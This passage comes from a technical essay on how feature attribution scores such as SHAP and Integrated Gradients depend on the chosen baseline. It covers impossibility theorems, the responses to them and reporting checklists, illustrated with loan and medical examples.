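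Scores from different baselines shouldn't be ranked together. In the loan case, late payments score 6 relative to the accepted applicant, and debt scores 4.5 relative to the typical one. Ranking these two scores together would put late payments first, although debt scores higher than late payments in both comparisons. Converting the scores to shares doesn't help, because debt accounts for 60% of the difference from the accepted applicant but 225% of the difference from the typical one.

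A high score also doesn't show which feature the applicant should change. Income has the lowest score relative to the accepted applicant, but raising it to 64,000 dollars would lower the risk to 24.75% and get the loan approved. The income score covers only the gap between 50,000 and 60,000 dollars, and closing that gap alone isn't enough for approval. Paying off 7,000 dollars of debt would also get the loan approved, and the scores don't measure which change is easier for the applicant.

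Even the direction of the change can be wrong. Take $f = a - 1.5ab$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$:

| Input $(a, b)$ | Output | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| (2, 1) | −1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

The score of $a$ is positive and grows as $a$ increases, but the output falls because the score of $b$ falls faster. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a model that predicts heart disease. Among patients similar to one examined in the paper, the SHAP scores for age rose with age, but increasing that patient's age while keeping everything else fixed lowered the predicted risk. This can't happen in an additive model (a sum of separate functions of each feature), because each score then depends only on its own feature.

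Finally, a score describes the model, and the model may use a feature that has no effect on the outcome it predicts. Suppose blood sugar is 5 in a healthy person who hasn't eaten, diabetes adds 3, and a recent meal adds 2. A model can detect diabetes perfectly by computing $(\text{sugar} - 5 - 2 \times \text{meal})/3$, where "meal" is 1 after a meal and 0 otherwise. For a diabetic patient who has just eaten, the output is 1. Relative to a healthy person who hasn't eaten, blood sugar scores 1.67 and the meal scores −0.67, although the meal has no effect on whether the patient has diabetes.

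The score is negative because the model subtracts the effect of the meal from the blood sugar reading, not because eating protects against diabetes. *cc-Shapley* (2026) also has a diabetes example, in which high values of one feature get negative Shapley scores without lowering the risk of the disease.

The scores can also differ between models that make the same predictions, as with the rectangle models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) points out that a tree model's scores can reflect interactions between features while a linear model's can't, even if the two make identical predictions on new data. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no full ranking of strongly correlated features can be both faithful and stable. In its simulation, the order of two correlated features with equal effects flipped about half the time.

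### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) turned some of these warnings into a general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They consider a user who sees only the scores and wants to know how the output would respond, for example whether it would rise or fall, if one feature moved by up to $\delta$ from its current value.

The result covers every method that satisfies completeness and is also linear. A method is linear, in their sense, if it treats additive models one feature at a time, so that each feature gets the score that its own function would give it alone. SHAP and IG meet both conditions. There are also two assumptions:

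- The baseline, or at least part of the baseline distribution, differs from the explained input by more than $\delta$ in the feature of interest.
- The model could be any member of a rich class, which includes functions that behave in a given way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size form such a class.

Under these assumptions, any score is compatible with any behaviour near the input. The proof constructs a model that depends only on feature $j$ and has the desired behaviour $g$ near $x_j$. Because the method is complete and linear, the score of feature $j$ must be

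$$\phi_j = g(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\big[f(X_j)\big],$$

where $X_j$ follows the baseline distribution. Changing the function far from $x_j$ changes the average on the right without affecting $g$, so the score can take any value.

For example, suppose a model's only feature, $x$, is 0 at the baseline and 10 at the explained input. One model outputs $0.4x$. Another model's output rises steadily from 0 at $x = 0$ to 6 at $x = 8$, then falls by 1 per unit. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 4 at the input, so the feature scores 4 under both. Increasing $x$ from 10 to 11 raises the first model's output to 4.4 but lowers the second's to 3.

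The theorem shows that if a rule uses scores to tell rising models from falling ones, its guaranteed success rates on the two kinds of model add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. The same limit applies to rules for telling whether the output responds to a feature at all, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of cancer trials by Ruishan Liu and colleagues, which concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the survival results. Under the theorem, a near-zero value doesn't justify that conclusion without further knowledge of the model.

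The result doesn't make the scores wrong as a way of dividing $f(x) - f(x')$ among the features. Sarpong and Commey overstate the result when they say it shows that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. If the model is known to be linear, for instance, SHAP and IG recover its local behaviour exactly.

### Whether a better baseline helps

The theorem applies to a realistic or physically meaningful baseline, such as the accepted loan applicant, just as it does to a black image, unless the baseline's value for the feature is within $\delta$ of the explained input's. When the values are that close, the score in an additive model is the exact change in output for a move within the range the user asked about.

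A family of simple models shows how much the distance between the baselines and the input can matter. Let $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and explain the output at $x = 1$. Bilodeau and colleagues state that the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope for 25 to 50% of these models whenever the average of $X^n$ over the baselines $X$ is between 0.5 and 1. Their claim needs a further condition, such as baselines that average zero. For $n = 2$ and baselines of −0.9 and 0.9 in equal parts, the signs disagree for 31% of models. With 0.9 as the only baseline, $X^2$ still averages 0.81, but the signs disagree for only about 1%.

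A baseline close to the explained input is therefore better for predicting the effect of small changes. But it may be the wrong one for the original question, because an accepted applicant can differ a lot from a rejected one.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, ten for each of five tabular and three image datasets. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores predicted the network's response. SHAP and IG did little better than guessing in almost every case. IG generally did better when the baseline set every feature to its minimum than when it set every feature to its mean, but with either baseline it was often close to guessing. The plain gradient and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

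They suggest running the model on the changed inputs instead. This is easy for one feature, as with the applicant's income, but takes many runs when many features can change together. For ten features, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the cases in which changes of up to 5% in the features move the output by over 1%. The estimate assumes that the output can't change faster than the features.

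### Responses to the theorems

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, blame the axioms. They prove that for smooth models, any method that is complete and linear, and gives unused features a score of zero, produces scores approximately equal to the gradient times $x - x'$. This approximation is close if the model has little curvature and small changes to the model can't change the scores much. This explains why the scores can be a good guide to local behaviour when the model is nearly linear.

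They consider completeness too restrictive and propose building attributions from simple box-shaped functions instead. In one version, a feature's score is the average output when that feature keeps its actual value and the others vary uniformly over their ranges. These scores don't add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so we can't use them to answer the applicant's question.

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask what a user learns from existing explanation methods. They compare all the models that could have produced a given prediction with those that could have produced both the prediction and its explanation. They call an explanation informative if the second set is less complex, as measured by how well its members can fit random labels. By this definition, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but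 informative for trees of limited depth, given enough data points.

The plain gradient is also uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, so abandoning baselines doesn't solve the problem. Günther and colleagues suggest that IG may behave differently but don't analyse it. They conclude that developers have to supply something extra, such as a limit on the model's complexity or evidence that the explanation stays similar for nearby inputs.

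The explanation cards in the heart disease study put this into practice. A card shows the SHAP scores of the 50 most similar patients and how much the prediction can change when one feature varies and the others stay fixed. If that range is wide, the card warns the doctor not to read the scores as the effect of changing the feature. Günther and colleagues want the provider of an explanation, not its user, to work out which interpretations are valid. They argue that cards could help providers comply with the EU AI Act, which requires them to supply the information needed to interpret a high-risk system's output. For stand-alone systems, this requirement applies from 2 December 2027.

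### Reporting the baseline

Sarpong and Commey regard dependence on the baseline as a fault only if a study doesn't state its baseline or presents its scores as the only correct ones. Their checklist for attribution studies has ten items, three of which cover the comparison and how the method carries it out:

- **Baseline (R3):** State the baseline, such as zero, the mean or a blurred image. For a baseline distribution, state where the baselines come from and how many there are.
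- **Absent features (R4):** State whether absent features take the values of a single baseline, or whether the method uses marginal or conditional filling.
- **Path or sets of features (R5):** For IG, state the path and the number of points on it. For Shapley values, state how the method samples sets of features and how many it uses.

A separate item (R7) covers reporting the random seeds and the size of the approximation error. In one example, an IG study of images reports a baseline blurred with a standard deviation of 30 pixels, 200 points along a straight line, and an error below 1% compared with using 2,000 points.

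The credit model example is less complete. It uses 1,000 baselines from the training data and reports "exact computation; no sampling error". That is true only for those 1,000 baselines, and no one else can reproduce the result without a seed or a list of them.

The checklist also doesn't ask for $f(x')$, which readers need in order to know what difference the scores divide. A full record for the loan case would be:

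| What to state | Loan case |
|---|---|
| Model and output | The formula above; risk of default in percent |
| Explained input | Debt 30, income 50, two late payments |
| Baseline | Debt 12, income 60, no late payments |
| Reason for the baseline | The applicant asked about someone the lender accepted |
| Preprocessing | Debt and income in thousands of dollars, with no further scaling |
| Absent features | Baseline values |
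| Method | Baseline Shapley values, averaged over all six orders |
| Outputs | $f(x) = 30$ and $f(x') = 8$ |

If the preprocessing standardises the inputs, the record should include the means and standard deviations, and specify whether the baseline values are given before or after standardisation. For a baseline distribution, the record should include the sampling rule, the seed and the model's average output over the baselines.

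Readers can use $f(x')$ to check their setup before computing any scores. Someone who enters the baseline's debt in dollars but its income in thousands gets an output of 8,000 instead of 8. But a matching output doesn't guarantee that the baseline is the same. An applicant with a debt of 15, an income of 75 and no late payments also has a predicted risk of 8%, but using that applicant as the baseline changes the score for debt from 13.2 to 10 and the score for income from 2.8 to 6.
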